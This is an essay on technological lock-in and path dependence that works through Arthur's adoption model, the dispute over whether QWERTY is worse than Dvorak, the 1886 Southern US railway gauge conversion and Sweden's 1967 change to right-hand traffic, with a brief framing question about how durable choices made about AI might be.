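# Technological Lock-in and What It Suggests About the Durability of AI

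## What technological lock-in is and how it arises

Technological lock-in is the persistence of a technical choice because changing it would cost too much or require too many people to switch together, even if an alternative might be better. Often, the people who live with the choice did not make it. For example, more than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces that width to horse-drawn coal carts at a small group of mines near Newcastle, England, where the engineer George Stephenson happened to gain his early experience. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but trains now run on this one at 300 kilometres an hour.

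Some technical choices, such as railway gauges, last a long time, while many others disappear within a few years. How long such choices last, and why, is a somewhat urgent question for AI because a fairly small number of companies are now deciding which chips, model designs and trained-in priorities a great many people will use. Some writers fear that the values guiding powerful systems could become more or less permanent, which they call value lock-in. Whether a choice about AI could outlast a railway gauge depends partly on what keeps the gauge in use, which economists have debated since the 1980s.

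Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. For example, the first few people to cross a snowy field leave a track, and later walkers follow it even where another route would have been just as short. A cooling cup of coffee is not path dependent, because it reaches room temperature however hot it was at the start. Paul David, the economist whose account of the QWERTY keyboard made the idea famous, defines a path-dependent process in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) as one that cannot shake free of its own history.

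Technological lock-in makes it hard for people to leave a technology, even if they dislike it. For example, a group of friends may stay on a messaging app that several of them dislike because nobody wants to leave alone. Lock-in usually arises from increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. A common make of car is easier to get repaired, for instance, because more mechanics have worked on one. When the gain comes from being compatible with other users, as with a telephone, which is useful only if other people have one too, economists call it a network effect.

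Switching costs are easy to confuse with sunk costs. A switching cost is what a user must still spend in money, time or retraining to change technology. For example, a customer who moves to a new bank has to redirect every regular payment. A sunk cost is money already spent that can't be recovered, like the price of a non-refundable train ticket. A sensible person deciding whether to switch considers the switching costs but ignores the sunk costs. Sunk costs can still keep old equipment in use, because the owner compares the running cost of the old machine with the full price of a new one, but that effect ends when the old machine wears out.

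Lock-in can outlast the machines it began with. Puffert points out that none of the track or rolling stock of the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet the gauge survives. This is because rails and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. A converter, which lets two incompatible systems work together as a travel plug adapter does, weakens this constraint.

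### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard account of how lock-in arises comes from W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford. He first set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected it over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It has since been cited more than 13,000 times.

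In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each chooses whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it. Half of them are type R, who prefer A on its own merits, and half are type S, who prefer B. Arthur uses "small events" to mean whatever determines the order in which the two types arrive. An observer knows everything about the market except that order, so each arrival looks to the observer like a coin toss.

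| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The a and b terms are base payoffs, which are higher from A for R adopters (a_R > b_R) and higher from B for S adopters (b_S > a_S). The terms r and s are how much each earlier user of a technology adds to its payoff for R and S adopters, and both are positive under increasing returns. An S adopter chooses A once a_S + s × n_A exceeds b_S + s × n_B, which rearranges to n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s. Similarly, an R adopter chooses B once B's lead passes a corresponding threshold.

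Puffert gives a numerical example adapted from Arthur's. Each adopter gets a base payoff of 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the technology chosen. The threshold is therefore a lead of (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20 users. Suppose A has 80 users and B has 59. An S adopter, who prefers B, would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 from B, and so chooses A. R adopters already prefer A, so everyone chooses A from then on, and its lead grows by one with each new adopter.

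Until that happens, A's lead rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S does. This is a random walk between two barriers, at a lead of 21 for either side, and it eventually hits one of them. The average wait is 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals, if an adopter who faces an exact tie chooses the technology she originally preferred. If each earlier user added 1 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall from 20 to 2, the barriers would be at a lead of 3, and the market would lock in after an average of 3 × 3 = 9 arrivals. Where network effects are strong, there may be very little time to change course.

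If two technologies start level, each wins half the time. A lead of ten early customers raises A's chance of winning to 31 in 42, about 74 per cent, even though the lead is not evidence that A is better. Diminishing returns would erase such a lucky lead. For example, the best dam sites are used first, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive as more people use it. Later buyers then turn to the alternative, and the two technologies share the market in predictable proportions.

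Nothing so far implies that lock-in does harm. If 1,000 earlier adopters had split evenly between A and B, the next S adopter would get 10 + 50 = 60 from B. If all 1,000 had chosen A, she would get 8 + 100 = 108 from A, even though she likes it less than B.

Lock-in becomes a problem when a better technology arrives. With 1,000 users, A gives an R adopter a payoff of 110. A new technology, C, has no users, so it would need a base payoff above 110, eleven times A's base payoff, to win its first R adopter. If C were merely twice as good as A, no one would adopt it. The subsidy needed to bring S adopters back to B also grows with A's lead, from 0.1 just after the market tips to 98 at a lead of 1,000. Arthur says a government that wants to keep both technologies in use is on a "razor-edge", because a subsidy large enough to bring back the losing technology can drive out the winning one.

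All of this assumes that the thousandth user adds as much as the tenth. Suppose instead that the gains stop at 100 users, and that B was stuck at 50 when A pulled away. An S adopter now gets 18 from A and 15 from B, and the gap stays at 3 however many more people join A. A subsidy that starts at 3 and shrinks as B grows would have to cover only about thirty adopters. By then B has 80 users and also gives S adopters 18, so they choose it without a subsidy, while R adopters stay with A. The bar for C, which was 110 and rising, also drops to a fixed 20. Arthur drew the general conclusion that two technologies can share a market once returns level off.

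Later economists have loosened other assumptions. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) reviews this work and concludes that lock-in is transitory. Arthur's model starts with an empty market that only two technologies ever enter, whereas real incumbents face new rivals all the time. A rival that is compatible with the established technology has an easier start, and if it reaches a critical mass of users, the feedback begins to work in its favour. Two technologies can also coexist, even when the gains from adoption never run out, if some adopters have strong enough preferences.

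Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, are less hopeful. In their simulations of Arthur's model, lock-in persisted even when the strength of the network effects changed by orders of magnitude. Stronger pushes could dislodge the winner, but the market then tended to lock in to the other technology. They argue that escape requires a third force besides the market and the technology, possibly public policy. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because a closed contest between two technologies is very hard to leave and an open one is easier. We need evidence about a given market to know which kind it resembles, and a model can't supply that evidence.

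### Three degrees of path dependence

In the R and S version of the model, nobody makes a mistake, because neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur used a second set of payoffs, with identical adopters, to show how a market could settle on the wrong technology. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. B's payoff would overtake A's after thirty adoptions, but the first adopter chooses A because it offers 10 rather than 4, and everyone who follows has even more reason to do the same. Counted in blocks of ten, a hundred adopters get a total of 1,450 from A, when they would have got 1,750 from B.

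In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the best-known attack on this literature, Liebowitz and Margolis ask who is supposed to know these numbers. If nobody knows them, nobody has made an avoidable mistake, and if somebody does, that person can make money by preventing the mistake. On Arthur's figures, an owner of B could pay the first ten adopters a little over 6 each and the next ten a little over 3. After that B would need almost no help, and the owner could recover the outlay of roughly 90 from later customers. The argument is good where a technology has an owner, but Arthur assumed that his technologies were open to all, and nobody owns a railway gauge or the convention of driving on the left.

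Liebowitz and Margolis later sorted path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice constrains later ones but does no harm. Their example is a boy who parts his hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when it was made. In the third degree, which is remediable lock-in, a better option was known and attainable, either at the time or later, but people failed to take it. They argued that only the third degree is a real market failure, and they found no convincing case of it.

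They illustrated the scheme with home video recorders, where the VHS format beat Sony's Betamax. The outcome was first-degree if the formats were equally good. It was second-degree if Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers could not foresee, and third-degree if most buyers preferred Betamax all along but each failed to realise that the others did too. The evidence does not fit either account in which the worse format won. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS had a larger cassette that allowed a longer playing time, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. *Consumer Reports* tested picture quality four times and preferred VHS twice and Betamax once.

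A stronger candidate for the third degree is the small coal wagon used on British railways. Puffert relies on estimates by the historian Scott that large modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. The alternative was well known, but the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation, and the savings would appear only after a large share of the fleet had been replaced. The small wagons remained in use until the state nationalised the railways and the coal mines after the Second World War.

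Even this case is disputed. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a cheap way to deliver coal in small lots, though Scott showed that few customers benefited from that. The harder problem is that Scott did not ask whether the gains would have covered the cost of changing the law and the ownership, so the wagons may belong in the second degree. Puffert responds, surely rightly, that a loss of this size is interesting whichever label it gets.

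David's deeper objection is to how the third degree is defined. He uses lock-in to mean that a system has entered a region around a stable outcome, good or bad, and cannot leave without an outside shock. On his reading, the third degree describes people who stay put even though they would all gain from moving, after paying every cost of the move. Rational people would not stay put for long, so the category is nearly empty by definition. The definition also takes the cost of escape as given, when a different early decision might have made the escape unnecessary.

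The scheme is still useful for deciding whether to change an existing standard, because somebody would have to pay the conversion costs. It is a poor guide to what the original choice cost. Someone choosing a standard now, before any conversion costs exist, can learn more from David's question.

Much of the disagreement about lock-in comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a choice persisted after the reasons for it had gone, which dates and documents can usually establish. The second is that the choice was inferior to some alternative. This is harder to show because the losing technology seldom received the same investment. Nobody knows, for example, how good steam cars would be after a century of development. The third is that somebody could have avoided the loss, and the existence of a rival design is not enough to show this. In *QWERTY in the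 Long Run*, the economic historian Richard Langlois (2009) frames the test as whether any other institutional arrangement would have chosen better with the knowledge of the time.

These three tests have to be applied separately to keyboards, city sites, power stations and character codes. A choice can pass the first test and fail the other two, as the hair parting does.

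## The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of a bad standard that nobody can get rid of. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, developed the layout in the early 1870s with James Densmore, who financed the work. Nearly every English-language computer and phone still uses it. Economists have argued since 1985 about whether it is worse than the alternatives, and the two experiments central to the debate tested a total of 52 typists.

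### How the letters got their places

In early 1871 Sholes's machines still had their keys in alphabetical order. Each key worked a typebar, a metal strip with a letter on the end. The typebars hung in a circle under the paper and swung up to strike it from below, and neighbouring bars tended to jam if the typist hit their keys in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the printing, so after a bar stuck, every further keystroke printed the same letter until somebody lifted the carriage to look, as David explains in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

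By late 1872 Sholes and Densmore had moved to an early version of QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, went through about 600 of Densmore's papers and found a letter of 5 November 1872, his second on the machine, that he typed on the new keyboard. He complained that he had "to unlearn as well as learn", but by the end of the letter he was getting "quite familiar" with it. He thought the change made "little or no difference".

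Densmore did not explain why they had moved the letters. The partners' correspondence is full of worries about speed, which casts doubt on the popular story that they wanted to slow typists down. In 1877, for example, Sholes calculated that sixty words a minute would leave a sixth of a second for each letter.

Another story is that Sholes took a list of the most common letter pairs in English and separated their typebars. The economist Neil Kay doubts that such a list would have helped. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), he points out that a random arrangement of 44 typebars puts any given pair side by side only 2 times in 43. A dozen common pairs therefore have a better than even chance of all ending up apart. The alphabetical layout already kept the most common pairs apart, but it had trouble with moderately common ones, such as L and U.

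Numbers and punctuation marks could sit between letters as buffers, but there were only 18 of them for 26 letters, so some letters had to be neighbours. Kay noticed that the neighbours in QWERTY are letters that English hardly ever puts together, such as F and V. To test this, he searched the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* for pairs of letters whose typebars were side by side in QWERTY. He found 146, about one every 1,000 words, and half were in proper names or words related to "enjoy" and "neighbor".

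In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay repeated the test on Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, using the slightly different typebar circle of an 1896 Remington. The table also shows results for an alphabetical keyboard and for the layout that August Dvorak, a University of Washington professor, patented in 1936.

| Layout | Clashes in *Life on the Mississippi* | Clashes in *A Tale of Two Cities* |
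|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

These margins are too large to be luck. Sholes had found a very good solution to his jamming problem, whether or not he could have stated the rule behind it. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Dvorak, who designed his layout some sixty years later for fingers rather than typebars. Kay's counts don't show which layout is faster on a machine that doesn't jam.

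Typewriters without typebars arrived fairly soon. Lucien Crandall's typewriter of 1879 carried its type on a revolving sleeve. The Blickensderfer, another such machine, had an "Ideal" keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, and those ten letters can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. In the 1890s other makers introduced typebar machines that printed where the typist could see. Galbraith and Kay note that these could still jam when two bars reached the paper together, so the original reason for QWERTY faded gradually. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

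### David's explanation

David asked why the industry settled on QWERTY just as the engineering case for it was weakening. The layout's early lead was tiny. Remington, which had made Sholes's machine since 1873, nearly went bankrupt over it in 1878, and there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. David thinks the industry chose QWERTY because of touch typing, which pioneers developed on the Remington keyboard late in that decade.

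He gave three reasons why this mattered. One was what he called technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter is worth more to an office that can hire people who know the layout. Firms bought the machines, but they had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another firm.

Economies of scale then widened the lead. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave students more reason to learn QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist gave offices more reason to buy the machine. David compared this to drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, it settles at a stable mixture, and any mixture is equally likely. One colour takes over only if the chance of drawing it rises faster than its share of the urn, as happens under the unlimited increasing returns in Arthur's model. David's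 account therefore depends on the strength of the feedback, which he did not measure.

David's other reason was the "quasi-irreversibility" of training. Retraining typists was getting more expensive, while changing the keyboard on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. Liebowitz and Margolis later reported that converting an old typewriter to a new layout cost only $5 in the 1930s. They meant this as evidence that switching was easy, but it fits David's account equally well, because there the main expense was retraining typists.

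None of this requires QWERTY to be a poor layout, but David also said that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He cited speed-typing records, an Apple advertisement claiming that Dvorak was 20 to 40 per cent faster, and wartime experiments by the US Navy.

### Is Dvorak faster?

The Navy experiments supposedly showed that retraining a typist on Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days of the typist's return to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined this claim and the rest of the record and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They retold the story for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason magazine. They had searched for the Navy report in the Library of Congress, the National Archives and other places before finding a copy held by Dvorak International,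 a group located in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

In the 1944 experiment, the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. A comparison group of 18 typists got extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent from a starting speed of 29 words a minute.

The two groups are hard to compare. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either of them. The Dvorak group had well above average dexterity, which makes their slow starting speed suspicious, and there are no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. The Navy also scored the groups differently. It used the first and last tests for the Dvorak typists, but averaged the first four and the last four for the QWERTY typists because three of them had started with a net score of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated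 that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

Dvorak was then a lieutenant commander in the Navy and its leading expert on time-and-motion studies. According to Galbraith and Kay, he ran the experiment and wrote the report. He also owned the patent on the keyboard and had already received at least $130,000 from a Carnegie body for earlier studies. These conflicts of interest seriously compromise the experiment, though its findings could still be right. The payback claim is also hard to believe. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out in Reason that it implies a return of about 2,200 per cent a year, which every large typing pool in the country would have had to overlook.

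The federal government considered moving to Dvorak in the 1950s and commissioned its own test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill. The Dvorak group improved more slowly and was less accurate. Strong's 1956 report advised against the change, and the government dropped the idea.

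This was a better experiment than the Navy's, but it still had only ten typists in each group. They were also experienced QWERTY typists with years of habits to unlearn. Strong's result is a good reason not to retrain such people, but it is weak evidence about beginners, who are the ones who would have gained if the industry had chosen a different layout in the 1890s.

Other tests suggest that any advantage is small. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists were still slightly below their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group the same amount of extra QWERTY practice, which usually increases speed too. Liebowitz and Margolis cited three ergonomic studies that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, and concluded that it had no clear advantage.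 Kay objected that an advantage of a few per cent should be enough to win in a competitive market.

Both sides have a point. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and then makes a typist 5 per cent faster. She needs 2,000 hours of typing to recover that time, which is about a year of full-time work. An employer who expects her to leave before then would be sensible not to retrain her. A beginner, who has to learn some layout anyway, would gain the 5 per cent without extra training.

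### The dispute over what QWERTY proves

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed David's history of the market. In the popular version, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a Remington when he won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. But typing contests were common. A week later McGurrin won another in New York with 95.8 words a minute to May Orr's 95.2, so he was evidently not the only touch typist. The following February Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Manufacturers also ran placement services for typists, so the maker of a better keyboard could have supplied trained operators with it.

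This shows that QWERTY had serious rivals, but not that it was better than they were, and Osborne's speeds suggest that it wasn't. David's theory predicts roughly this kind of outcome, where a standard wins without a clear advantage.

Sceptics also made the simpler argument, as *The Economist* did in April 1999 in an article reposted by the Independent Institute, that the QWERTY standard is efficient if retraining is not worth its cost. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) rightly called this reasoning circular. A company that already employs 3,000 QWERTY typists faces a different choice from the one the industry faced in the 1880s, when hardly anybody could touch-type.

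David also argued that the sceptics should bear the burden of proof. Where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best technology to win, so anyone who thinks QWERTY is the best should have to show it. But the theory gives no reason to expect the worst technology to win either, so David's own claim that QWERTY was the wrong system also needed evidence. He did not defend the Navy experiment, and said it was "just plain silly" to think that the case for path dependence depended on the quality of one keyboard. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves his original example with little support.

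David's more useful objection is that comparing layouts on today's keyboards leaves out what typists may have lost on several generations of manual machines, where each key needed a firm push. Those losses could matter even if the layouts are now equally good, but he did not estimate them.

Galbraith and Kay go further than Liebowitz and Margolis and deny that QWERTY was an accident. They think Sholes deliberately kept rarely paired letters together and treated the rule as a trade secret because the courts would not let him patent an abstract principle. His 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but does not claim it. The main evidence for secrecy is that the partners' papers hardly mention the keyboard, but the partners might equally have thought it unimportant, as Densmore's remark about "little or no difference" suggests.

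Their case that QWERTY also suits the fingers is even weaker. Typists are generally faster when successive letters fall to different hands. Galbraith and Kay examined the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triplets in English, and found that QWERTY alternates hands on six of the pairs and four of the triplets, a better overall record than Dvorak's. But fifteen combinations are a very small sample of the language. Galbraith and Kay also cite earlier work that used a standard formula for how long a movement takes and found a slight overall advantage for Dvorak.

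In 2011 Kay thought his test strongly supported David and Arthur on path dependence, but his 2025 paper uses it against them. The earlier reading seems better. David never said that Sholes arranged the letters at random, and his 1985 article describes the layout as a response to jamming. David uses "historical accident" to mean a cause unrelated to the interests of the people who later live with the result. Jamming in a Milwaukee workshop in 1872 is a good example, since it has nothing to do with the interests of someone typing on a laptop.

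### Why it survived the computer

A computer user can switch to Dvorak for free in the settings menu. The Apple IIc had a built-in switch for it by 1985, and David correctly guessed that few people would use it. Liebowitz and Margolis, and later Galbraith and Kay, take the fact that so few people switch as evidence that QWERTY has no serious disadvantage, and it is some evidence. If Dvorak were 20 to 40 per cent faster, typists would make up 100 hours of retraining after 250 to 500 hours of typing, and many people who type for a living would surely have noticed. But people could easily pass up an advantage of 3 or 4 per cent. Many wouldn't benefit in any case. Galbraith and Kay cite a study of 168,000 volunteers in which self-taught typists were sometimes almost as fast as people trained to use all ten fingers.

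Free remapping removes the cost of new equipment, but the typist still has to retrain. Retraining had been the larger cost since the 1890s, so computers changed less than they seem to have. Typewriters wear out, but typists carried their QWERTY skill from manual machines to electric ones and then to computers. Children also keep learning QWERTY. They have nothing to unlearn, but they learn on the keyboards at home and at school, which manufacturers have laid out for people who already know QWERTY.

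The contest between VHS and Betamax is often presented as a second QWERTY, but it is even harder to judge. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, points out that a keyboard needs to do well only on speed and accuracy, both of which researchers can measure. Buyers of video recorders also cared about picture quality, playing time, and the cassette's size and durability, and their purchases are the only evidence of how they weighed these against each other. VHS didn't keep the market for long after it won. Switching to DVD required no retraining, and a household could keep its old machine to play its tapes.

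QWERTY has lasted more than 150 years and has outlived the typebars that gave rise to it. Whether anybody has lost much as a result is far less certain. The more believable estimates of the Dvorak layout's advantage range from nothing to about 6 per cent. Dvorak may also have been the wrong rival to test, because the industry settled on QWERTY in the 1890s, four decades before Dvorak's layout appeared. The alternative on sale at the time was the Ideal keyboard, which neither the Navy nor Strong tested.

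## Changing a standard across a whole country

A typist can leave QWERTY on her own, but some standards require nearly everyone to change at about the same time. A railway that changes its gauge alone can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours, and a driver who changes sides alone will soon cause a collision. The railways of the American South changed gauge together in 1886, and Sweden's drivers changed sides together in 1967. The United States set out to go metric in 1975 but stopped partway, and Japan has had two incompatible kinds of electricity supply since the 1890s.

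### The Southern railways in 1886

At the start of the 1880s, nearly 70 per cent of the railway track in the American South had rails 5 feet apart. In other regions, about 95 per cent of the track was standard gauge, or close enough for the same trains to run on it. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how railways moved freight cars between the two gauges. A steam hoist lifted each car off its wheels, and workers rolled a set of the other width underneath.

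The hoists were an expensive converter. Cars on mismatched wheels damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific spent $33,355 on hoists and transfer staff in 1885, or 21 per cent of its net income, not counting the cost of delays.

Most companies could not solve the problem by converting alone. Gross models two connecting railways, one at the border and one further south. Suppose conversion costs each of them 5. If the border railway converts alone, it saves only 4, because the hoists move to the other end of its line. If the southern railway converts alone, it loses money by adding a second break to the journey. If both convert, the border railway saves 10 and the southern one saves 6. Both would gain from converting together, but neither has a reason to go first. The Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, two large railways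 with big markets on their own lines, did convert independently in 1881 and 1885, which put more pressure on the rest.

Most of the big Southern railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which had been fixing freight rates since 1875. They agreed at its annual convention in July 1885 to convert their tracks the following year, and in February 1886 they committed to doing so on 31 May and 1 June. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection. This was half an inch wider than standard gauge, but the same trains could use both.

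C. H. Hudson, who worked for one of the converting companies, the East Tennessee, Virginia & Georgia, described the work in an 1887 engineering paper that Scientific American reprinted in its supplement. Years before the change, the company already had a rule that workshops shape axles so that a press could later push each wheel an inch and a half inwards, though many workshops ignored it. In the weeks before the change, crews drove new spikes 3 inches inside one rail and pulled out most of the old ones that would be in the way.

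The company also rehearsed by converting a quiet line of about 100 miles from Selma, Alabama, on 20 April and another 200 miles about a week before the general change. Staff from other divisions came to watch or help each time. The trials showed that a gang of about 25 men slowed down after five or six miles, so the eight-mile sections in the original plan were too long. On the day itself most gangs started at 3:30 in the morning, and each man got $1.50 no matter when he finished. Some other railways offered prizes to the fastest gangs, which encouraged the men to leave out spikes. Freight traffic across the South stopped for about three days.

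Hudson estimated the total cost at about $1.33 million for 14,500 miles of track, or $92 a mile. Track labour on the day of the change cost about $140,000, roughly a tenth of the total. Most of the rest went on rolling stock, materials, and track work before and after that day. Gross counts fewer miles, 13,006, probably because Hudson included sidings, and puts the cost at no less than $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. Neither total includes the new locomotives that some companies bought because their old ones were not worth converting.

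The Cincinnati company spent nearly twice as much per mile to convert its track as the larger Louisville & Nashville, but its total bill was only about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of the breaks in gauge. It could expect to recover the money in about nineteen months, even without counting any new traffic.

Gross estimated the change's effect on trade from the cartel's records for 52 routes between Northern ports and Southern inland cities, covering 1883 to 1890. He compared railway traffic with steamship traffic, because steamships never had to cross the gauge border. He also compared short routes with long ones, because the hoists added the same cost to any journey and so mattered most on short trips. On the shorter routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent. On a 500-mile route, the shortest in the data, his estimates imply that rail traffic grew by about 50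 per cent and steamship traffic fell by about 30 per cent. The effect disappeared at around 700 to 750 miles.

Customers got better service but hardly any of the savings. Freight rates stayed the same on nearly every route for which Gross found rate tables, and total shipments grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones. Investors seem to have expected the railways to keep the gains. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville had risen 17 percentage points more than the general movement in railway shares would predict.

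Gross attributes this to the cartel's control over prices. In his model, even a cartel that sets the most profitable rate would pass on only a quarter of what it saves by removing a break in gauge. If a transfer cost 8 cents per hundred pounds, as it did for steamship cargo at Savannah in 1908, the most profitable price cut would be 2 cents. The members' rate committee needed unanimous agreement and almost always deadlocked, so members may not have thought a 2-cent cut worth negotiating.

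Gross also thinks the cartel made the conversion possible, because it gave the companies a place to agree and kept rates high enough for them to recover the cost. In a price war, rival lines would have had to pass on the whole saving and could not have paid for the work. His point about prices is more convincing than his point about agreement, because the railways could also meet through the Southern Time Convention, a body of operating officers. In October 1885 it agreed to call the meeting that fixed the date. Railways elsewhere in the country had also given up three other gauges by the early 1880s. Gross accepts that the South might eventually have converted without a cartel, though perhaps later and more gradually.

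### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although drivers in all the neighbouring countries kept to the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which put the driver next to the kerb with a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. According to a review by the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag (1961), government experts recommended in 1935 that the country change sides without delay because it would cost more later.

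The public disagreed. In a referendum on 16 October 1955, 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left. The Swedish government (1955) reported 2,139,996 votes to stay, 400,061 to change and 41,630 blank ballots.

Parliament approved the change anyway in May 1963, by almost six votes to one. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, the American highway official David Baldwin gives the main reasons. The Council of Europe and the Scandinavian Council had urged the change. About 1.5 million vehicles had crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and forecasters expected at least 15 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedes driving abroad and foreigners driving in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings.

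The experts of 1935 were right about the cost. The table combines Baldwin's figures with the estimate in the Swedish government's bill, *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition till riksdagen angående övergång till högertrafik* (1963).

| Date of change or estimate | Cost in millions of kronor |
|---|---|
| Change in 1943 | 16 |
| Change in 1946 | 27 |
| Change in 1959 | 215 |
| Estimate in the 1963 bill, for a change in 1967 | 400 |
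| Estimate at the time of the change in 1967 | over 600 |

Some of the increase was inflation, but most of it probably came from the growing number of vehicles, signs and junctions that Sweden would have to alter. The final figure was about $120 million, or 5 per cent of what Swedes spent on motor transport in a year.

British estimates from the same period seem to show the opposite pattern. In July 1963 the transport minister, Ernest Marples, tentatively estimated in Parliament that switching Britain to driving on the right would cost about £200 million with five years' warning, £100 million with ten and £35 million with fifteen (Hansard, 1963). The two patterns are compatible because announcing a distant date is different from postponing the decision. Once people know the date, they can replace worn-out equipment with equipment that will suit the new rule. Until a date is announced, they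 keep buying equipment that somebody will have to convert. Sweden went without a date for 28 years after the experts' report, and Britain has never set one.

Sweden's four years of warning gave operators time to replace or convert their buses, which had doors on the wrong side for driving on the right. Of the 7,700 buses in service at the changeover, 4,020 were new, and 1,500 of those had doors on both sides so that they could run before and after the switch. Another 2,900 got new doors, and 630 were completely rebuilt. Operators had to retire only about 1,000 buses at least a year early. Cars needed little except new headlamps, because their steering wheels were already on the correct side.

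Vehicle owners paid for their own headlamps, and the government paid for nearly everything else with a temporary vehicle tax. This gave bus companies and towns less reason to resist, but motorists who had voted against the change had to help pay for it. The parliamentary committee report on the tax (Riksdag, 1963) lists proposed rates from 20 kronor a year for a motorcycle to 100 for a lorry or bus.

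A national commission of six people ran the preparations with help from two advisory groups and a staff of specialists. Workers installed or replaced about 220,000 signs, many of which stayed covered until the day of the change. They painted the new road markings white beside the old yellow ones, and drivers were to follow the yellow lines before the change and the white lines afterwards.

The commission's researchers also tested whether drivers should practise beforehand. In a simulator, people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had stayed on the left throughout. A survey of Swedes who had come home from driving abroad gave a similar result. The commission therefore waited until the changeover to train people to drive on the right.

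At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, traffic in Sweden moved from the left to the right side of the road. Most of the country had stopped driving for five hours, but parts of Stockholm stopped for 28 so that crews could finish their work. In the first days, nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind pedestrians which way to look. A survey still found that the average driver drifted back to the left at least once.

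Popular Science reports 157 accidents across the country that day, far fewer than usual. Baldwin found that over the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the normal rate for the season and total accidents were about average, though more cyclists and moped riders than usual were hurt in the first few weeks. Sweden had also lowered its speed limits, and drivers were on their guard. *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), a report by Sweden's transport analysis agency, Trafikanalys, puts road deaths at 1,313 in 1966, 1,077 in 1967 and 1,262 in 1968. By 1970 they were back to 1,307.

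These numbers show that the switch did not cause the bloodbath its opponents had predicted. Its long-run effect on road safety is harder to establish. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimates that driving on the right cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that an earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. He matched Sweden with a weighted mix of other European countries after 1967, when they all drove on the right, and measured how far Sweden had differed from that mix before the switch.

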